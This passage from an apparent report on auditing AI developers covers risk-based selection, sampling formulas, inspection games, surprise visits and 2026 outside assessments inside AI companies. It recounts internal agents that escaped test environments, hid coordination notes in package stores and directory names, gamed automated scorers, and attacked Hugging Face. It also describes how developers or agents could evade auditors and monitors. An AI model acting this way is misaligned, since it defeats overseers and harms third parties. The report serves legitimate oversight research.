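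If several components use the same automated control with the same settings, the auditor may test it as one control. An auditor of an AI developer could do this with monitoring software that runs on every cluster, but would have to confirm that the settings match. The IAASB similarly warns that reports of overdue customer accounts may look alike across a group even though different software produces them.

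The auditor must record the reasons for the choice and revise it as evidence comes in. If tests turn up more failures than expected, the auditor may add components. If management restricts access so much that the auditor couldn't form an opinion on the group's accounts, the auditor must decline the work or withdraw. Where the law doesn't allow that, the auditor does as much of the audit as possible and then states that they can't give an opinion.

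### How the FDA ranks drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has ranked drug factories by risk since its 2005 fiscal year. Before that, it mainly followed a rule to inspect US factories every two years. In 2012, Congress replaced the fixed interval with a risk-based schedule for both US and foreign factories.

The FDA manual *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2018) sets out the agency's procedure for choosing which sites to inspect, as revised in 2023. Staff start with a catalogue of factories that make drugs for people and remove those that other programmes cover, such as makers of medical gases. A model gives each remaining site a risk score. Inspectors receive a list of the highest-scoring sites, and its length depends on how many inspections the agency can carry out.

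The score depends partly on the product, since sterile drugs and drugs whose helpful dose is close to a harmful one carry more inherent risk. It also depends on how many patients use the factory's products, how long ago the FDA last inspected it, and its compliance record. Recalls, manufacturers' alerts and reports of side effects count as warning signs. Since a 2022 law, the compliance record of the factory's country or region has counted too. The factors come from data, expert judgment or both. The manual lists them but doesn't give their weights.

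The FDA puts any site that has never had a routine inspection on the list, whatever its score. If a factory claims that it no longer makes drugs for the American market, the FDA investigates and takes the site off the list only after confirming the claim.

AI auditors have only partial substitutes for the information behind these two systems.

| Information | Group auditors | FDA | Nearest substitute for an AI auditor |
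|---|---|---|---|
| A list to choose from | The companies and units included in the group accounts | A catalogue of factories | The developer's own declaration; Epoch AI's partial map of data centres |
| Size or exposure | Share of assets and transactions | Number of patients exposed | Compute used, number of users, reach of internal agents |
| History | Errors and weak controls found in past audits | Inspection records and recalls | Very few earlier audits; the company's incident tickets |
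| Warning signs | Unexpected movements in the accounts | Alerts and side-effect reports | Unexplained chip-hours, employee reports, public incidents |
| Inherent danger | Unusual or complex transactions | Type of drug and how patients take it | Results of dangerous-capability tests |

The lack of past inspection results is probably the most serious gap. The FDA can compare its risk scores with what inspectors later found and use the results to improve its model. An AI auditor who gives past incidents twice the weight of recent changes is guessing. The list of facilities and records to rank is also a problem, because the developer usually writes it.

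### Choosing criteria for an AI developer

The two systems suggest most of the criteria an AI auditor needs, and work on AI developers supplies the rest. A model's capability matters because a more capable model can do more damage if a safeguard fails. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, suggests that light checks may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold. An agent's permissions also matter, because a fairly ordinary model that can change code and open network connections may deserve more attention than a stronger one that can only answer questions. Brundage and colleagues point out that internal tools may have broader permissions than the public product.

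The size and novelty of a training run indicate how far a new model might differ from those the company already understands. Past incidents and recent changes matter for the same reasons as in a group audit. The auditor should also consider how much other evidence exists. Auditors can partly check a training cluster against bills and meter readings, but the minutes of a release decision may be the only record of what managers knew.

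Limited time, money and computing power restrict how much an auditor can check. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power, and may expose company secrets. The IAASB accepts that budgets may restrict which components auditors choose, but doesn't accept a small budget as an excuse for gathering too little evidence.

### Ranking six candidates

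The example below applies six of these criteria to an imaginary developer and leaves cost until later. The scores are illustrative and run from 0 (no concern) to 5 (great concern). A high "evidence gap" score means that little other evidence would reveal a problem.

| Candidate | Capability | Permissions | Size and novelty | Incidents | Recent change | Evidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
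| Flagship training cluster | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Leased inference site | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Internal agents' transcripts | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Checkpoint store | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Release-decision minutes | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Fine-tune for one customer | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The next table shows each item's total score twice, first with equal weights and then with triple weight on size and novelty. The last column gives the estimated time to examine each item.

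| Candidate | Total, equal weights | Total, size tripled | Auditor-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal agents' transcripts | 19 | 21 | 12 |
| Fine-tune for one customer | 18 | 20 | 4 |
| Checkpoint store | 17 | 19 | 5 |
| Release-decision minutes | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| Flagship training cluster | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Leased inference site | 14 | 22 | 15 |

The two data centres rank last when all factors have equal weight, but first and second when size counts triple. Doubling the weight of size is enough to tie the training cluster with the transcripts. An auditor who cares most about undeclared training runs could defend the heavier weight, while one who worries about agents escaping control would reject it. The auditor should therefore choose the weights before seeing the totals, publish the reasons for them, and check whether a modest change would alter the selection.

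The totals are also only a rough measure of risk. A score of 18 doesn't mean 20% more risk than a score of 15. Four of the six items get a 5 for capability because they all concern the company's most capable models, so the same concern raises all four totals. Adding scores can also hide a severe problem when an item's other scores are low. Auditors can guard against this by examining any item that scores 5 for permissions, whatever its total.

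Suppose the auditor has 20 days. Working down the equal-weight ranking, the auditor could examine the transcripts and the fine-tune in 16 days, skip the checkpoint store because it needs five days and only four remain, and spend two days on the minutes. Ranking items by points per day instead would put the minutes, the fine-tune and the checkpoint store first, and these take 11 days together. The transcripts need 12 days and would no longer fit, so the auditor would never open the item with the highest risk score. It would be better to use the time a risky item requires to decide how much of it to read, and so read a sample of the transcripts.

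### Four errors of selection

An auditor can examine every chosen item correctly and still be wrong about the company if they treat one part of it as if it represented the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. They warn that auditors can easily come to focus on whatever is simplest to assess, even if the greater risk is elsewhere. All four types of abstraction error they describe can start with a poor choice of what to examine.

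Portfolio blindness occurs when the auditor chooses the most visible or best-behaved model. A developer also has older checkpoints, internal research models, previews for business partners and versions adapted for particular customers. It may have sent custom weights to a customer-controlled data centre. A favourable report on the public chatbot could be accurate and still mislead anyone who assumed that these other models were equally safe. Auditors can reduce this risk by asking for a list of all variants before choosing any.

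An auditor may choose the right model but the wrong settings or date. The developer can change the model's instructions, filters, tools or memory without changing its parameters. The developer may also send some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day. Brundage's group calls this configuration drift. The auditor therefore needs dated settings from the live product to compare with the settings used in the tests.

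A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts seems safe when tested separately. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat, yet help to carry it out as part of an agent that divides the job into many small steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe. An auditor who selects the model, the filter and the access rules separately may learn little about how they work together. It is better to select at least one complete task and follow it from the user's instruction to the agent's final action. In the July breach, for example, a test of one agent alone wouldn't have shown what many agents would do with a shared message board.

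The last type concerns security. A company may protect its public service very well while leaving its training systems, stored weights or internal code exposed. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen. A thief with the weights can run the model without the public product's filters and monitoring. An auditor should therefore start with whatever would be most damaging to lose and check every route to it.

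To avoid such errors, the paper recommends combining evidence about models and systems, about computing hardware, and about governance. The 20-day plan above leaves out hardware. The auditor could instead spend ten days at the training cluster, four on the fine-tune, two on the minutes and four on a sample of the transcripts.

### What happens when the developer learns the scores

Risk scores tend to be higher for problems that are already visible. Closely watched teams record more incidents, so auditors may keep returning to them and finding more problems, while a poorly monitored team keeps its clean record. The IAASB similarly warns auditors against collecting evidence because it is easy to get, without asking whether it is relevant and reliable.

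The developer can also learn what raises a score, since after two or three audits its staff will know which records the auditor tends to request. A dishonest company could then lower its score by dividing a large run into small jobs or moving risky work to a team that has never attracted attention. Frontier Model Forum describes how outside assessors usually repeat tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible use of time if the developer is honest, but a dishonest one could make a repeat test less likely by reporting a result far from the threshold. Keeping the scoring weights secret, as the FDA appears to do, would help for a while, but each round of requests reveals a little more about them.

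A stronger protection is to choose some items without using the scores. The IAASB suggests making the choice of components partly unpredictable where fraud is a concern. The auditor in the example might reserve four of the 20 days for items drawn at random from the full list, including those at the bottom. Most of these will probably be fine, and checking them leaves less time for items that look more dangerous. The accounting standards don't specify what share to reserve, and an auditor with only a week might reasonably keep it very small.

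Choosing some items at random also lets auditors check whether the scores predict serious problems. If low-scoring items have serious problems as often as high-scoring ones, the auditor should change the scoring weights. Auditors who examine only high-scoring items cannot make this comparison.

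## Random selection and surprise visits

A risk ranking reflects what the auditor already suspects, so a record containing a problem nobody has thought of can stay at the bottom of the list for years. Choosing some records at random gives every record on the list a chance of selection, and staff who have worked out the risk scores can't predict which ones will be drawn. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors choose some of their targets at random for the same reasons.

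A random sample is only as reliable as the list it is drawn from. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, warned that an inspected party might tamper with the set of items before the inspector draws from it. An AI developer could do this by leaving a job off the list, or by joining fifty transcripts into one so that they share a single chance of selection. The developer should therefore fix the list first, for example by giving the auditor a hash of it. The auditor should then draw the random numbers, because an outsider can't tell a random sample from a chosen one if the developer runs the draw.

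### How many items to draw

Suppose a list holds N items, d of them are bad, and the auditor draws n at random without putting any back. The first bad item escapes if it is among the N − n items left undrawn, which has a chance of (N − n)/N. If it escapes, N − n − 1 undrawn places remain among the other N − 1 items, so the second bad item escapes with a chance of (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). Continuing through all d bad items gives

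chance of missing all = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − d + 1)/(N − d + 1).

The detection probability is one minus this product. If d is small compared with N − n, every fraction is close to the first, 1 − n/N, and the product is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to b, the chance of a complete miss that the auditor will accept, and solving for n gives

n = N(1 − b^(1/d)).

With 1,000 items, 10 of them bad, and an accepted 5% chance of missing all the bad ones, b^(1/d) is 0.741 and the auditor needs to check about 259 items. The exact product gives 258. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the short formula to plan nuclear inspections. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr found that the formula overestimates the sample size by at most three items in the cases that matter for those inspections.

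A few extra items can matter when the list is short. If 10 of 20 release decisions lack a required signature, the short formula gives a sample of six sets of minutes, though four are enough. The IAEA's closer approximation for such cases, 0.5(1 − b^(1/d))(2N − d + 1), gives five.

The number of bad items matters far more than anything else in the formula.

| Bad items among 1,000 | Items to draw for a 95% chance of including one |
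|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 50 | 59 |
| 100 | 30 |

The size of the list matters much less if the share of bad items stays the same. When 1% of the items are bad, the auditor needs to sample 259 from a list of 1,000 and 300 from a list of 100,000.

An auditor who trusts the developer may want to start with a smaller sample. A standard on audit sampling from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), adjusts sample sizes to what the auditor already knows about the target. This is reasonable for honest errors, but a developer that planned to cheat would have a good reason to build up a clean record first, so that the auditor would sample less.

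The formula also works for compute. IAEA inspectors divide the amount of material a violator would need by the amount in one item, which gives the smallest number of items the violator must falsify. The earlier example had 100,000 chips running for 90 days and a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 7 million chip-hours. An auditor could divide the quarter into 9,000 blocks, each covering 1,000 chips for one day, or 24,000 chip-hours. The hidden run would fill at least 292 blocks, so an auditor who chose 92 blocks at random would have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them.

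A small scattered sample can be more likely to catch a hidden run than a much larger sample of whole weeks. If the auditor chose three of the 13 weeks in the quarter, the sample would contain 2,100 blocks, but the chance of catching a run that used the entire fleet for three days in one week would be only 23%. With 92 scattered blocks, the chance is about 95% whether the run used every chip for three days or 3,200 chips for the whole quarter. Sampling chips in Shavit's scheme is effective for much the same reason.

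### When the auditor doesn't recognise the problem

An auditor can draw a bad item and still not notice anything wrong with it. If the chance of recognising a bad item is q, each one is caught with a chance of about q × n/N, and the formula becomes

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − q × n/N)^d.

In the example with 1,000 items, a reader who recognises half the bad ones has only about a 75% chance of finding any in a sample of 259. Raising that to 95% requires a sample of 518. A reader who recognises one in five can't reach 95% even by reading all 1,000, because the chance of missing all ten bad items is still 11%.

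Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) describe a more exact version for nuclear material in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*. They calculate the chance that the sample contains each possible number of falsified items, including none, and weight it by the chance that the inspector recognises none of them. Recognition depends on how the violator cheats. Emptying four cylinders falsifies few items, but any scale will show it, while taking a little from each of 700 cylinders falsifies them all in a way that only a very precise instrument can detect. The IAEA therefore calculates the detection probability across the whole range of such strategies and reports the lowest figure.

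A developer could likewise hide a run by taking about 3% of the chip-hours in every block. Every block the auditor drew would then contain part of the run, but the auditor would have to notice that 3% of its chip-hours were unexplained. If the logs normally leave 5% unexplained, the hidden run would look like ordinary gaps in the records.

The recognition formula treats failures to notice bad transcripts as independent, which may be too optimistic. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann distinguish random measurement errors from systematic ones, which affect every item in the same way, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*. If an AI agent disguises its commands with a trick that the auditor's software can't detect, the software will miss all ten bad transcripts. If the software has a 50% chance of being able to detect the trick, the sample of 259 has a detection probability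 of about 48%, and reading more transcripts with the same software barely raises it. Adding a second reader who works differently would be better.

Another weakness of the short formula is that it assumes all items are alike. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, pointed out that this is generally not quite true even of nuclear material. It is much less true of agent transcripts, because some are a thousand times longer than others and give far more chances for something to go wrong.

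### Rare events and stratified samples

Random sampling is a good way to find habits. If staff skip a required check in one release out of ten, a random sample of 30 releases will almost certainly include an example. It is also a good way to estimate proportions, as METR's team did when it drew 100 messages to check how complete its transcripts were.

Random selection is very bad at finding rare events. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment in one transcript out of 100,000. An auditor who reads 300 random transcripts has about a 0.3% chance of seeing such a case. To have a 95% chance of finding the only such transcript in a store of 100,000, the auditor would have to read 95,000, which would take about 19 working years at 20 transcripts a day.

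A clean sample of 300 supports only the weaker conclusion that fewer than about 1% of the transcripts are bad. In a store of 100,000, up to about 1,000 could still be bad. That might be acceptable if the problem is a missing signature, but not if it is an agent attacking another company.

Auditors can improve their chances with stratified sampling, which means dividing the list into groups and drawing from each separately. Suppose the store has 20 bad transcripts, all from the 2,000 agents that were allowed to open network connections. A simple random sample of 300 has about a 6% chance of including at least one. If the auditor draws 200 from that group and 100 from the other 98,000, the chance rises to 88%. But if the 20 bad transcripts are all in the larger group, the chance falls from 6% to 2%. The benefit therefore depends on how well the auditor can predict where the problems are, and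 risk scores can help with that. Drawing a few items from every group leaves some chance of finding problems if the prediction is wrong.

Someone who knows the plan can also divide a violation between groups. Bevill and colleagues work through a uranium enrichment plant with invented but realistic figures. It stores depleted, enriched and natural uranium in separate groups of cylinders, and the violator needs enough for one bomb. The violator does best by taking about 80% of the required amount from a single enriched cylinder, where the chance of detection is 8.8%, and the rest from depleted uranium, where it is 2.6%. The chance that inspectors detect either theft is

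1 − (1 − 0.088) × (1 − 0.026) ≈ 11.2%.

An auditor who plans inspections for each group separately, assuming any violation would occur entirely within that group, can overestimate the chance of catching it. A developer with several clusters could exploit this by running part of an undeclared job on each, so the auditor should also calculate the probability of detection across the whole company.

### Automated screening before human reading

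To find rare events, auditors usually have to screen all the records with software first. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they use a crude test on many items and better instruments on fewer. According to the IAEA, the crude test can be as simple as tipping a container to check that its weight is about right. Lu and colleagues show how to calculate the sample size for each test.

Suppose a program screens all 100,000 transcripts. It flags 90% of bad ones, and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, which makes about 500 false alarms. If one transcript is bad, and a person who recognises 80% of bad transcripts reads 300 of the flagged ones at random, the chance of finding it is roughly

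0.9 × 300/500 × 0.8 ≈ 43%.

Without the program, the chance would be 0.24% for the same person reading the same number of transcripts. These rates are invented, and the real ones may be hard to measure. An auditor can measure false alarms by reading flagged transcripts, but would need an enormous sample of unflagged ones to estimate how often the program misses a rare event. Planting known examples in the store is a practical alternative, though a program that catches them may still miss what its designers didn't anticipate. The mistakes METR's AI readers made at OpenAI are a reason to test the screening program before relying on it.

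### Inspection games

The calculations so far give the chance of finding a violation that has already happened, but inspection can also discourage people from committing one. Mathematicians study this with inspection games, models in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking a rule. The field began with arms control in the 1960s, and Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace its spread to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. They present inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which the person being tested can choose how to behave after considering what the inspector is likely to do.

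The simplest game has one possible violation. Say that a violator gains 1 if nobody catches it and loses 9 if somebody does, while obeying the rule brings 0. If the chance of being caught is p, the violation is worth on average

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p.

The expected payoff from a violation is negative when p, the probability of inspection, is above 0.1, so an inspector who always recognises a violation can deter it by inspecting slightly more than one time in ten. More generally, p must exceed gain ÷ (gain + loss). *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives an equivalent threshold for a state that has signed an arms control treaty. If an inspection detects a violation only half the time, the inspector must inspect twice as often, with p above 0.2.

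Avenhaus applied a similar model to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In this model, the best rate of checking is the fare divided by the fine, and he reports that the real figures roughly matched it. The fines should also equal the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. One reason, according to Avenhaus, was that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors before they could start checking. Staff at an AI developer could likewise learn to recognise auditors who always sign in at the same reception desk.

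In Dresher's game, the inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a longer series of periods, and the other side can count the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends the game to repeated violations and gives the best probability of a visit in each period. With one visit, two periods and a penalty equal to the gain, the inspector should visit in the first period with a probability of only 1/3, because a visit then leaves the violator free to do anything in the second. With four periods, the best probabilities are 20% for each of the first three and 40% for the last.

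An auditor with one surprise visit a year could use those figures for the four quarters. Alternatively, the auditor could make a separate random draw each month, with a 1/12 chance of a visit. The average is still one visit a year, and even after a visit, the company can't rule out another that year. But about 35% of years would have no visit.

In Dresher's game, an inspector can catch a violation only while it is happening. This assumption fits an unguarded server room or an unwatched monitor, but not a training run that leaves logs and checkpoints. If the developer has kept those records, a visit in December can still uncover a violation from March.

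Von Stengel shows that an inspector does better by publicly committing to a random schedule, because the inspected party then obeys the rules for as long as any visits remain. Avenhaus reaches a similar result for inspections that sometimes raise false alarms. An auditor could therefore announce that each cluster has a 10% chance of a visit every month and keep only the result of the draw secret. The company would need some way to check that the draw was fair, because the announcement would not deter violations if the company didn't believe it.

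### Whether the game fits an AI company

Inspection games assume that a violation is a deliberate, strategic choice (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996, *Inspection games in arms control*). Officials have objected that this insults states that have signed a treaty in good faith. Avenhaus answers that showing that obeying the rules is a state's best choice requires working out what the state would gain by breaking them. Auditors could give the same answer to a developer that resents being analyzed this way.

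A harder problem is that people within a company have different incentives. A manager who skips a safety test to meet a launch date may earn a promotion, while the company pays any fine two years later, perhaps after the manager has left. A penalty that would deter the company's board may have little effect on the manager who makes the decision. Penalties for individuals, or a rule that holds back bonuses until after the audit, would bring the manager's incentives closer to the company's.

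The gains and losses are also largely unknown. Suppose a developer could make $10 million by releasing a model early and faced a penalty of $1 million, the Illinois maximum for a first violation. To deter it, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 10/11, or 91%. If inspections found only half of the violations, even constant inspection would not be enough. The loss of customers and reputation could easily exceed the fine, but nobody can estimate it reliably. The value of a lead over competitors is just as uncertain, and may be much greater than $10 million.

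The model also depends on a penalty that someone will actually apply. The White House Accord has none, and the audit requirement in Illinois doesn't start until 2028. If a developer expects a bad finding to lead only to a private conversation, the penalty of 9 in the example might be closer to 0.1, and the required chance of being caught would rise from 10% to 91%.

Many failures don't come from a decision to break the rules. An engineer may forget to turn monitoring back on after a repair. Avenhaus considers the equivalent in Munich, passengers who forget their monthly tickets, and finds they make little difference to the result. Such lapses could make a large difference at an AI company, because carelessness may cause most of the serious failures. The AI system can also cause harm by itself, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, without weighing the benefits of the attack against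 a possible fine for OpenAI.

A penalty can still help indirectly by persuading the company to spend more on monitoring. But if auditors punish every failure they find in the logs, the company may keep fewer logs. It is safer to punish missing records and concealed failures more severely than failures that staff recorded and reported themselves. Random inspection is useful for accidents mainly because it finds them, whether or not anyone was afraid of being caught.

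### Surprise about timing, place and topic

A surprise visit usually means the auditor arrives without warning, but an auditor can also announce the date and keep the place secret, or announce both and keep the topic secret. Each kind of surprise prevents different preparations and burdens the developer in different ways.

Surprise about timing matters most for conditions that staff can change quickly and that leave no record, such as a door propped open or an alarm that nobody answers. With a day's notice, staff can fix these for the length of the visit. Rewriting three months of job logs so that they still agreed with the cloud bills would be much harder. Surprise visits require the developer to be ready at all times, with escorts on call and somebody available who can stop work safely. The developer also has to admit outsiders at short notice without being fooled by an impostor, a serious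 concern for a company that guards valuable model weights.

If the auditor names the day but not the site, the developer can't send its best staff to the right building or remove equipment it doesn't want inspected. Every site has to be ready for a visit, including small ones that have never been visited, and the developer needs advance agreements with cloud operators and landlords. Other tenants may object to strangers near their machines. Baker estimates that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips under a treaty, including interruptions to data centres, could be similar to or lower than those states accept for nuclear inspections. His estimate is rough and concerns governments, but it suggests that disruption alone is not a good reason to rule out visits.

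If auditors don't reveal the topic of an inspection until they arrive, staff can't rehearse answers or tidy the relevant files beforehand. An auditor might arrive on the agreed day and ask for every incident ticket from a week in May that was picked at random that morning. The developer needs to keep its records searchable and have lawyers ready to remove customer data and privileged documents quickly, but it doesn't have to admit anyone unexpectedly or open another building. Some of the burden falls on employees, who may have to interrupt their work to explain a file they last opened months ago.

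An auditor who works inside the company every day can't make a surprise visit, but can still inspect records without warning. In principle, METR's staff at Anthropic could pick an incident at random each Monday and read about it before anyone else knew which one they had chosen. An auditor who has to send each request to a company contact and wait three days loses most of that advantage, even when working on site.

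Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be free to adjust the scope of an audit as issues emerge. For an embedded auditor, that freedom may matter more than the right to arrive unannounced. It also protects against the people working alongside the auditor learning the auditor's habits and interests over time. The company's systems may record which files the auditor opens, so even direct access isn't completely private. Opening a dozen randomly chosen files along with the important one makes it harder for the company to tell what the auditor is looking for.

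## What outside auditors examined inside AI companies in 2026

In 2026, outsiders who worked inside AI companies had little freedom to open files at random. They worked under agreements, and the company had usually settled the subject, dates or publication limits before they arrived. METR did most of the work that has become public. It assessed four developers in the spring, investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI in the summer, and began studying Anthropic's research in August. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees a longer-term place inside the company, on different terms.

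| Engagement | Who chose the records | What the outsiders could see | What the company could keep out of print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February–March | METR and each company, by agreement | Internal models with their raw reasoning; private information on how the company used and monitored them | Any non-public information about itself, but not the report as a whole |
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August | OpenAI set the period and put together the datasets; METR chose what to read in them | About 1,300 agent transcripts, the agents' message board, conversations with staff | Any non-public information |
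| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, August–October | METR made requests; Anthropic met most of them | Data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use; about 15 interviews | Any non-public information |
| METR's team at Anthropic, from October | METR, outside the excluded categories | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's own risk staff see them | Narrowly defined categories |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | Potentially checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems | In Apollo Research's case, staff remarks that nobody has confirmed |

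The outsiders examined models, records and people, but as far as METR and the companies have disclosed, none of them visited a data centre.

### Four companies in one assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

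Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR also used its own tests, the companies' system cards and other published research.

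METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was releasing a model. This is an improvement on testing at launch, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and may never release it. METR still had to rely on each company to say which of its models was the most capable. To check this, METR would need a checkpoint registry or a list of recent training jobs.

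METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation.

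METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in early 2026 but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

METR was unusually frank about the weaknesses of the process. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without public notice. A company that disliked where its private report was heading could therefore have dropped out, and the public report would have covered only the companies that stayed. METR also mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so it removed some supporting details without saying so.

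METR needs good relations with the companies to get access again, and it acknowledged that this affected its judgment. It objected to relatively few redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices do little to weaken a general conclusion about the industry, but they make the public report much less useful to an auditor deciding which of the four companies to examine first.

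### The investigation at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation was much narrower. OpenAI invited the team in after the breach. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR worked in its offices with Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

OpenAI made the first selection by limiting the investigation to the week of the attack, although its agents had been breaking through systems for about two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* recounts that the agents had begun leaving notes for one another during training runs in May. They left the notes in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and by late May they had found a flaw in it that gave them internet access. OpenAI took the compromised system offline and rebuilt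 it in early July. On 8 July the agents began leaving messages again, this time in directory names.

METR's 91-page report gives the most detail about the week OpenAI chose, when the agents were already well organised. For May and June, when stopping them would have been easier, the public has OpenAI's own 38-page report, which covers the whole two months in less depth. An investigator would want to ask what staff knew when they rebuilt Artifactory, and why rebuilding it didn't end the problem. Those questions concern the company's conduct more than the agents' behaviour, and they fall mostly outside the week METR's report covers in detail.

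Even that week's records were far too long to read in full. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, these would take three people nearly ten working weeks to read. A transcript of a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. If 500 of the 1,300 transcripts were that long, those alone would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work.

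The team gave most of this reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models that had taken part in the hack. Manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available, according to the report, as quoted in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI*. The researchers used small samples to check or measure particular points. For example, they used 100 messages to estimate how complete their transcripts were, and 30 trajectories (the step-by-step records of individual agents) to see how far one prominent coordinator's influence had spread.

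That coordinator had issued hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those posted on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. In nine of the 30 trajectories, the agent had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. If the sample was random, the share among all trajectories was probably between about 15% and 49%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the coordinator's work reached many agents, including some that never dealt with it directly. An investigator who had read only the coordinator's transcript could easily have missed this.

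The transcripts also showed why the agents had acted as they did. Many believed their assigned tasks were impossible, so they looked for other ways to get the answers or tried to make the automated scorer accept a false solution. Attacking Hugging Face became part of that effort. Roughly 700 agents took part. OpenAI's compute logs would not have shown any of this.

The decision to have AI agents read the records is harder to defend, although the team had little alternative. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The researchers didn't notice Sol lying about the records, but wrote that they weren't confident they would have detected it. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the AI agents that helped him, but he thinks future investigators probably will have one.

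A model from another developer would be more independent, but OpenAI would have to trust a rival's system with its internal records. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, could avoid this by running on OpenAI's own computers. It would probably make more mistakes than Sol, but they would be different mistakes, and the researchers could concentrate their own reading on the transcripts where the two models disagreed.

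### What METR asked for

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the breach, METR proposed that companies systematically log incidents in which agents act against the intentions of their developers or users. Outside researchers would lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 such incidents in the Frontier Risk Report, including cases in which agents escaped from test environments, invented results or hid what they had done.

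Under this proposal, investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together. They would also ask whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause in the model's training.

Transcripts alone can't show whether an agent would have gone further or what in its training caused its behavior. Investigators have to rerun the model with a changed task or a missing safeguard to answer the first question, and they need the training data to answer the second. METR asked for both kinds of access. At OpenAI, its team couldn't query the main model behind the breach, so it could describe the agents' stated motives in detail but couldn't test them experimentally.

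Choosing the worst incidents from a company's log is sensible if the log is reasonably complete. Nobody at OpenAI realised for two months what the agents were doing, which suggests that a log may not be. Investigators could reserve some time for transcripts that never led to an incident report, and use them to estimate how many incidents are missing from the log.

On 14 October METR also proposed terms for outside assessments. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA. Private interviews are probably the hardest of these to secure at OpenAI after it dismissed three safety researchers that month.

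### Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees got laptops, desks and access to internal systems. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This may help METR more than the system access, because newcomers to a large company seldom know which files exist.

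METR can choose what to examine within its access, and Anthropic can't veto what it publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. CNA's examples of these categories largely match the material METR's staff can't see. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

These terms came out of a difficult negotiation. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. CNA also reported that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can be the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. For example, with the architecture excluded, METR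 can still examine how Anthropic monitors its models, but it would have more trouble judging whether a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

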